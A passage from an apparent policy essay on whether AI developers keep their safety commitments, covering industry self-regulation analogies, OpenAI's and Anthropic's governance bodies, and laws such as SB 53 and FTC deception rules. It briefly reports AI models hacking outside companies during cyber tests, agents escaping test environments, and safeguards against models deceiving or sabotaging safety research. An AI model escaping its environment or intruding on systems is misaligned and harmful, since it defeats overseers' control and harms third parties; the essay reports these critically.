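or a probability of 60%. Now suppose the pause would cost the company a year's lead. A company that puts safety first might accept that half the time, and one that cares only about profit 5% of the time. The odds would rise to 10, and the probability to about 91%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a cheap pause should not change anyone's opinion of a company very much.

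One purpose of Anthropic's delay was to improve security, but even a developer that cared only about profit would want to prevent competitors from stealing its weights. Mythos is more informative because, by Amodei's account, Anthropic gave up part of its lead for several months.

Outsiders also see a biased sample, because they hear about the pauses companies take but rarely about the ones managers considered and rejected. A developer that pauses whenever doing so costs less than $1 billion, but never otherwise, could build a long record of restraint before facing a more expensive decision. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. The same essay quotes Amodei's view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

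### Grading the text and grading the conduct

Two 2025 studies took a more systematic approach than counting pauses. One graded what companies have promised, and the other what they have disclosed about their conduct.

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the people who do this work. They gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores so that others could check them.

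Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The median score for governance was 20%, but a company that combined its peers' best practices would have scored 75%. That gap is encouraging in one respect, because governance depends less on unsolved science than risk analysis does. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

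A cautious company would get a low score if its policy were short, and a well-written policy could earn a careless company a high one. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not match actual practice, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. They also applied the standards of industries with decades of experience to policies that were at most about two years old.

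In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what companies had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. They scored all 16 signatories, made up of the original seven and nine that joined later. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

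Even this study measured conduct indirectly, through what companies disclosed. A company that discloses nothing about its security scores zero, however well it guards its weights, and companies have sensible reasons to withhold details that could help thieves. The zeros show that outsiders had no public basis for believing that most signatories had kept the promise. Wang and her colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

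Neither study isolates the cases where keeping a promise was expensive. Publishing a report or setting up a bug bounty costs a large developer very little, and a company could do well on such items for years before it had to choose between a promise and an important launch. Evidence on that choice has to come from particular releases.

### Missed and disputed commitments

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provides one of the clearest examples, because it set itself a numerical limit. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline under the Seoul commitments, it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a piece for a campaign group called the Midas Project.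 xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is, if anything, a bigger risk when a model acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. Anyone could compare the two numbers, so the limit was precise enough for outsiders to spot the problem, but nobody outside xAI could make it withdraw the model or settle whether its exception was legitimate.

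In February 2026, OpenAI faced a dispute over the wording of its Preparedness Framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI classed as High for cyberattacks, and Gallagher argues that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. The independent commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. OpenAI may have believed its own reading, but it decided the question itself when it released the model.

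The same month, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the update. When asked again, Google said it had run additional evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that new model. If so, people used a new frontier model for a week before they could read about its safety tests. Google would then have published late, but this would not prove that it had skipped the tests.

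In earlier cases, developers published documents late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. Both companies had an arguable defence, since Google called its first release experimental and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model. But if a developer can choose how to label a model, it can decide when its promise to publish applies.

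Companies can also report incidents late. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026 during a test of its cyber abilities, and Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic, by contrast, found and announced three similar intrusions by its own models in July after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Nobody can count the incidents that companies don't announce and journalists don't ask about.

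Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without first preparing the tests for the next safety level, but this wouldn't strictly count as a violation because the company had already withdrawn its promise to do so. When asked why the tests weren't ready, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A study that counts only broken promises will therefore miss some cases in which a company abandoned a limit.

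These cases show that when a promise conflicts with a launch, the company usually gets to decide what the promise meant. They don't show how often developers fall short, since the Midas Project looks for violations and will find more than a random sample would. Karnofsky, who described the pressure at Anthropic to conclude that its models were below a threshold, doesn't believe that this pressure led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

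### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried voluntary rules for longer. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation worldwide. The American manufacturers' trade association responded by launching a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s. Members had to commit to a set of principles and to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and talking to nearby communities. They largely reported on their own progress, and the association had no real penalties for members that fell short.

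Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals, and weighted each chemical by how harmful it was. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would typically emit, so that they could compare members' factories with similar factories owned by other companies, before and after the programme began.

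The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than the ones that didn't. Members improved no faster than non-members once the programme was running, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly. One explanation is that the programme's good reputation protected all members equally, so a company could benefit without paying for cleaner production.

A comparison like this can't entirely rule out other differences between the two groups. For example, a company might have joined because it expected its pollution to be hard to reduce. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such choices in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). Their result was worse for the programme, with members' plants emitting about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

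AI developers' joint pledges share some features with the chemical companies' commitments, including general principles, self-reporting and a shared reputation. However, the leading AI developers are few and well known, so journalists and researchers examine them individually, and one company may find it harder to rely on the others' good reputation. But the danger of an AI model is much harder to measure than pollution, and the chemical companies fell short even though they had to report their emissions every year.

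### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators built a much stronger system after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. INPO inspects each plant, usually about every two years. Its teams include experienced staff from other operators, who can recognize a badly run control room and are hard to mislead. INPO grades the plant and discusses the results with the company's senior managers.

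Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why companies listened to INPO. The operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the industry, so each had a strong interest in how the others behaved. INPO compared plants' results in front of the industry's chief executives, which embarrassed the companies whose plants did poorly. The operators' mutual insurer took INPO's assessments into account, so a poor one could also cost a company money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, could fine a company or shut its plant down.

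American plants became considerably more reliable in the years after INPO's founding, with fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and companies had good financial reasons to keep their reactors running, so these influences are hard to separate.

INPO's system would be hard to copy for AI. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they could share their methods and let another operator's engineers into their plants. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's review. An AI developer may also hope to gain customers from a competitor's accident, whereas a nuclear operator had strong reason to fear an accident at another plant. INPO kept its plant assessments confidential, which made managers more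 candid with inspectors but meant the public had to trust a process it couldn't see.

Peer pressure sometimes failed even under these favourable conditions. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a scathing letter about the company's management, and the chairman and president both left in 1988. The plant did not restart until 1989.

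## Boards, trusts and committees inside the company

A company can set up a separate internal body to check managers' release decisions, rather than relying on managers to restrain themselves. How far this binds the company depends on who appoints the body, what information its members see, whether they can stop a release or only advise, and who can remove or overrule them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can only advise management.

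Members of an internal body can question the people who ran the tests. They can also act on suspicion alone, as executives can. But they usually depend on the company for information and staff, and sometimes for their appointments.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no seat on the board.

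On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave little further explanation. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

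The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that they had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They reinstated him because the staff could leave for Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Many employees also stood to lose money because a sale of their shares, at a company valuation of about $86 billion, was pending.

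The directors had also known too little about the business. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which would have been too late to veto it.

The crisis is an imperfect test of a veto over releases. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, and removing a popular chief executive alarms employees far more than delaying one model does. An internal body would probably do better with a narrower power that it can use without endangering the whole company.

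### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has such a power. It belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, whose board appoints the members. In October 2025 OpenAI made its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

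The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains several undertakings that bear on release:

- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release to go ahead.
- A separate contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
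- On these matters the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. They may not consider investors' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive on safety.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

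The committee has used its power. In May 2026 its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested delays to two models. He said its requests for more data had caused delays on other occasions, and he recalled no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, reports this testimony and calls it encouraging. Outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or at what cost, so they can't tell whether it has ever blocked a launch that management badly wanted.

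The coalition is less impressed with the committee's resources. It found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security". It is also unclear whether OpenAI told the committee that agents had been escaping their test environments in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Some of the coalition's members work for a legal group that is suing OpenAI over that attack, so they have a reason to look for failings. Still, OpenAI could answer several of these points by publishing the contract and describing the committee's staff.

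The committee also answers to the Foundation's board, which is not very independent of the company. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that OpenAI did not want a compliant committee. But the other nine directors have duties to both organisations, and they could outvote Kolter and Christiano if they wanted a more lenient one.

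### What the attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI can't remove the committee's veto as easily as a company can edit its safety framework. Under the memorandum, it must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing.

OpenAI promises that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, which suggests that OpenAI may not take this power away. But the next sentence of the memorandum requires OpenAI only to give notice of material changes, not to get consent, so OpenAI might argue that it may narrow the power after giving notice. The memorandum does not state how much notice is enough, although it sets 21 days for a change in who controls the company. A court would probably be reluctant to let the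 notice clause cancel the promise, but nobody has tested this in court.

The agreement protects the committee's power to refuse a release but doesn't require the committee to use it. If the members approve a dangerous model after an honest review, OpenAI has complied with the agreement. The attorney general could instead argue that the company's directors had put revenue before the mission, but he would need evidence of their motives.

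He may not see such evidence in time. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major corporate changes, such as a new controlling owner. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to give him test results before a launch.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged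 constructively with his office and that every major developer faces the same problem.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition. The state could bring both claims against a company that had made no commitments, so the case may not settle whether a court would defend the committee's veto. It does show that the attorney general is willing to sue. He had also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, which suggests that he had not learned all he wanted to know from the regular meetings.

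### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has less direct power over releases. It has five seats for trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing.

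The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It also has no veto over models. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to hear about it in time and persuade the directors to overrule management. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but that might provoke a revolt like the one at OpenAI, and the model could be on sale before the new directors met.

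In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the trust a larger role in outside review. Anthropic must now brief the trustees regularly, and they can request an external review of a risk report. Anthropic also needs their approval for its choice of reviewer, which makes it harder to pick a lenient one. These powers are useful, but a review may come after the models it covers have reached customers. The board can also amend the policy after only consulting the trust, so it could remove these powers without the trustees' consent.

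Anthropic's shares were trading by 20 November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (The Irish Times, 2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the market asking public investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. To limit those investors' influence, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, through a company called Founder LLC. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (The Straits Times) reports that a majority of the seven directs those votes, so four people can decide how to cast them.

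The trust's majority on the board may be weaker than the prospectus suggests. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregated news report, describes a board of seven. The trust alone elects three directors. The other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. The founders are likely to control this committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on it. If this account is right, the trust can count on only three votes in a dispute with the founders, one short of a majority.

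*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, even before the listing. The six directors in office could therefore have split three to three, and the chief executive would have broken the tie.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, though he expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He thinks the trustees are suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders can't check every way to change it. In 2023 the company said that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

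There is a reasonable case for giving the founders so much power. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt them financially, and a founder who wants to delay a model has less to fear from impatient shareholders than an ordinary chief executive does. If the founders care more about safety than the shareholders do, their votes make restraint easier. But the founders also run the company, and the arrangement does little to restrain them if they want to release a model.

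### What public benefit status lets others enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company generally have to pursue shareholders' financial interests, but directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance those interests against the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

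This mostly protects directors who choose caution. If Anthropic's board delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, shareholders would find it hard to argue that it had neglected its duty. The law gives much less help to someone who thinks the board has been reckless. Under Delaware's corporation statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the company's public benefit. A person harmed by a model therefore could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, though other laws might offer a remedy.

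Shareholders can sue over the balance if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $88.91 closing price Zinner reports for 20 November, $2 million equalled about 22,500 shares, so many investment funds would qualify. But they would probably lose. The statute protects a decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Developers release models on uncertain evidence, so a board could nearly always find a sensible person who would have approved the release. Most shareholders also gain from a successful launch, so few would want to stop one.

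The charter of OpenAI's for-profit company is stricter, requiring directors to disregard investors' interests on safety matters. The attorneys general obtained that rule through their authority over OpenAI's nonprofit. No charity controls Anthropic, so its public benefit status does not give them the same authority over it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies agreed on the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which asks each company to set up several internal checks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. They also agreed to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways",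 as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

An internal team must have enough authority to carry out these controls. An outside auditor checks whether the company has adopted the controls and given the team this authority. An independent board committee oversees the team and reads the auditor's reports. The company chooses the auditor, who doesn't need a government licence.

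The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers this arrangement a good way to avoid rigid regulation. An auditor might find a flaw before it causes harm, and after an accident the audit reports could help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake. These benefits seem real, especially for companies that had no board committee for such risks.

However, the agreement leaves open what "robust" means and what happens to a company that falls short. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcement, although federal regulators might act against a company that broke its public promise. Neither Duball nor the Cato Institute mentions any power for the committee to stop a release. An independent committee may also not last long if it opposes the person who controls the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, who described the agreement as "a start",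 holds a majority of the shareholders' votes and could replace directors who refused a launch.

### Staff who report problems

A board or trust can act only on problems it knows about, and employees often notice them first. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The updated policy adds reporting channels, prohibits retaliation and lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is valuable because the wording of safety frameworks is often disputed, and an employee may hesitate to make a formal accusation over an ambiguous sentence.

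A reporting channel achieves little if managers ignore the reports. Duball recounts that company emails seen by the New York Times show OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pressed for faster testing. The committee could have acted on these warnings only if someone had passed them on to it.

Employees who go outside the company take a greater risk. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time of the White House accord, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı* reports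 that, before their dismissal, the three had written to OpenAI's directors asking for independent safety audits. They warned that developers might lose the ability to observe how their models reason. OpenAI said it fully agreed with their recommendations.

The public doesn't know what the researchers shared or with whom, so it can't judge whether OpenAI punished whistleblowers or enforced a reasonable rule. A company has to protect its model weights and security plans because leaking them could cause serious harm. But even a justified dismissal may discourage colleagues from speaking to outsiders if they can't tell what they're allowed to share.

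California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers from retaliating against employees who work on severe risks and who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass its reports to their directors. The Act does not protect disclosures to a private safety organisation, so an employee with a serious concern is safer going to the attorney general.

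### Which bodies can say no

OpenAI's committee comes closest to making a limit enforceable. It can stop a model before release and has delayed at least two, and California can go to court if OpenAI tries to abolish the committee's veto. Anthropic's trustees can influence who sits on the board and who reviews the company's risk reports, but management can release a model without their consent. The board committees in the White House accord have even less backing, unless a company gives them a veto that its controlling shareholders cannot easily remove.

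For OpenAI's committee, better information may now matter more than stronger legal powers. Suppose, as an invented example, that it learns of a dangerous model in time in 70% of cases, votes to stop it in 80% of those, and prevails 90% of the times it does so. It would then stop

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504

or about half of all dangerous models. If its legal position were perfect, so that it always prevailed, the share would rise to 56%. If it instead learned of 95% of dangerous models in time, the share would rise to about 68%. Full-time staff who could run their own tests and talk to worried employees would therefore be a good investment.

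Anthropic could give its trust a similar veto over models above a certain capability, and write it into the company's charter so that the board alone could not remove it. The veto would matter most when managers, staff and investors all want a model released. The trustees would then face the kind of pressure OpenAI's directors gave in to in 2023. They would be more likely to resist it if an authority outside the company could back them.

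## Laws that hold a developer to its published promises

California can hold OpenAI to its memorandum only because a charity controls the company. For other developers, lawmakers have mostly let each company write its own limits but required it to publish them, and a company that departs from its limits can face a penalty. Older laws against deceiving customers and investors weren't written for AI, but they can have a similar effect.

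### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

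A company with less revenue that trains such a model has to publish a report with each release and tell the state about serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. A developer that gives its weights away and earns little could therefore release a very capable model without writing down a limit. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that this might require another law.

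The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and to comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, decides on deployment, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights. It only has to cover catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

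The Act sets no threshold, so it requires a company to withhold any model that helps novices make a pathogen only if the company has promised to do so. A company that has promised to weigh the evidence carefully only has to do that.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It can make the change without advance notice or anyone's consent, and its justification doesn't have to convince anyone else.

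The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company is following its framework. Only the state attorney general can sue over a breach of these duties, and the penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* cites failures to publish or update the framework, make the required disclosures, or report incidents as examples of violations. These failures are easy to prove, but it is much harder to prove that a company published everything on time and then misapplied its own threshold.

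Amendments weakened the bill before it passed. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. They also kept assessments of models in internal use from the public. Developers send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

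*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the best case for this approach. Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that the state can check and use to write better laws later. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but the argument rests on the state being able to check what companies disclose, not on trusting either company. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

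### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since enacted laws built on the same elements. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, lists them as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and closely follows California's law, so it holds developers to their own frameworks instead of a limit set by the state. It also cuts the maximum fines to $1 million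 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amended Act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining companies.

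Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. The audits could help most with the violations that are hardest to prove, because an auditor with access to the test records can compare what the company found with what its framework required. But an auditor can't check much against a vague framework. If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards, the audit may show only that the company considered its safeguards appropriate.

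Congress could override all three laws. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to some congressional offices in 2026, and critics objected that it would displace too much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong national standard, though he thought common federal rules made sense for disclosing tests and reporting incidents. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes his reply in full and says the draft does not come close to such a standard. The state laws consist mostly of disclosure and incident-reporting rules, so a weak federal law that replaced them could make fewer of developers' promises enforceable.

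### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in effect for less than six weeks when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it with GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was originally about what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework meant, but under the Act it was also about whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Fortune (2026) reports that the safeguards in dispute are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, and any statement that it had followed the framework might have been misleading.

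OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread an ambiguous passage. OpenAI interpreted the passage as covering only models that could also work on their own over long periods.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) provides some evidence for each side. It says the model can "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", which sounds like the ability OpenAI thought was missing. But it also compares the model to a colleague the user can steer as it works, and a model that people supervise throughout a long task may not be able to manage without them.

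A court would have to decide whether the good-faith exemption helps OpenAI. The exemption might protect a company that sincerely and reasonably said it had complied when it had not, but it covers only statements, not the separate duty to comply. The attorney general's best argument would therefore be that OpenAI broke its framework, whatever it believed at the time. OpenAI could answer that it should not be penalized over an ambiguous sentence, and judges are often reluctant to punish a company for choosing one of two reasonable readings.

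No official action appears to have followed the complaint. The attorney general may have investigated privately, decided he would lose, or thought a fine of around $1 million wasn't worth the work. Press reports of his November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack don't mention any claim based on the Preparedness Framework. Private citizens and campaign groups cannot bring the case, so if he does nothing, no court will decide what the sentence meant.

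The complaint still forced OpenAI to defend its interpretation in public. OpenAI said it had tried to clarify the framework's wording through the model's safety report. But a company that uses the document announcing a release to settle an ambiguity in its own favour has in effect decided for itself whether it complied.

### Deception and the Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces it, has used the same test for deception since 1983:

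1. The company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. It presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material.

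The agency has used this law for decades against companies that broke their privacy policies. No general federal law required most of these companies to have such a policy, but once they published one, customers could reasonably expect them to follow it. The agency might be able to treat safety frameworks the same way. If a developer tells customers that it tests every new model for dangerous abilities before release, and then skips the tests, the FTC could argue that the developer deceived them. The White House accord gave the agency another set of public promises to compare with the developers' conduct.

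On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks. FTC investigations often end without charges, and this one may have little to do with safety frameworks. Still, the agency can demand internal documents, which might show whether a company believed its own statements about safety.

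State prosecutors can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. In October, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly concealing certain risks and having inadequate safeguards, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. The concealment allegation resembles a deception claim. A court could in principle uphold it just by comparing what OpenAI knew with what it told people, without deciding how safe a model has to be.

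Deception law fits release decisions less well than privacy. Someone who gives a company personal data is relying on its privacy policy, but few people choose a chatbot based on its maker's policy on biological weapons. Large business customers may pay more attention, and the FTC can protect them too. The people most at risk from a dangerous release may never have been customers, and the company may never have promised them anything.

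The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. It typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it. In 2019, it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. Few AI developers would ignore a threat of that size, but the penalty came about eight years after the settlement, and an AI developer might replace its models a dozen times in a similar period.

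### Investors' lawsuits

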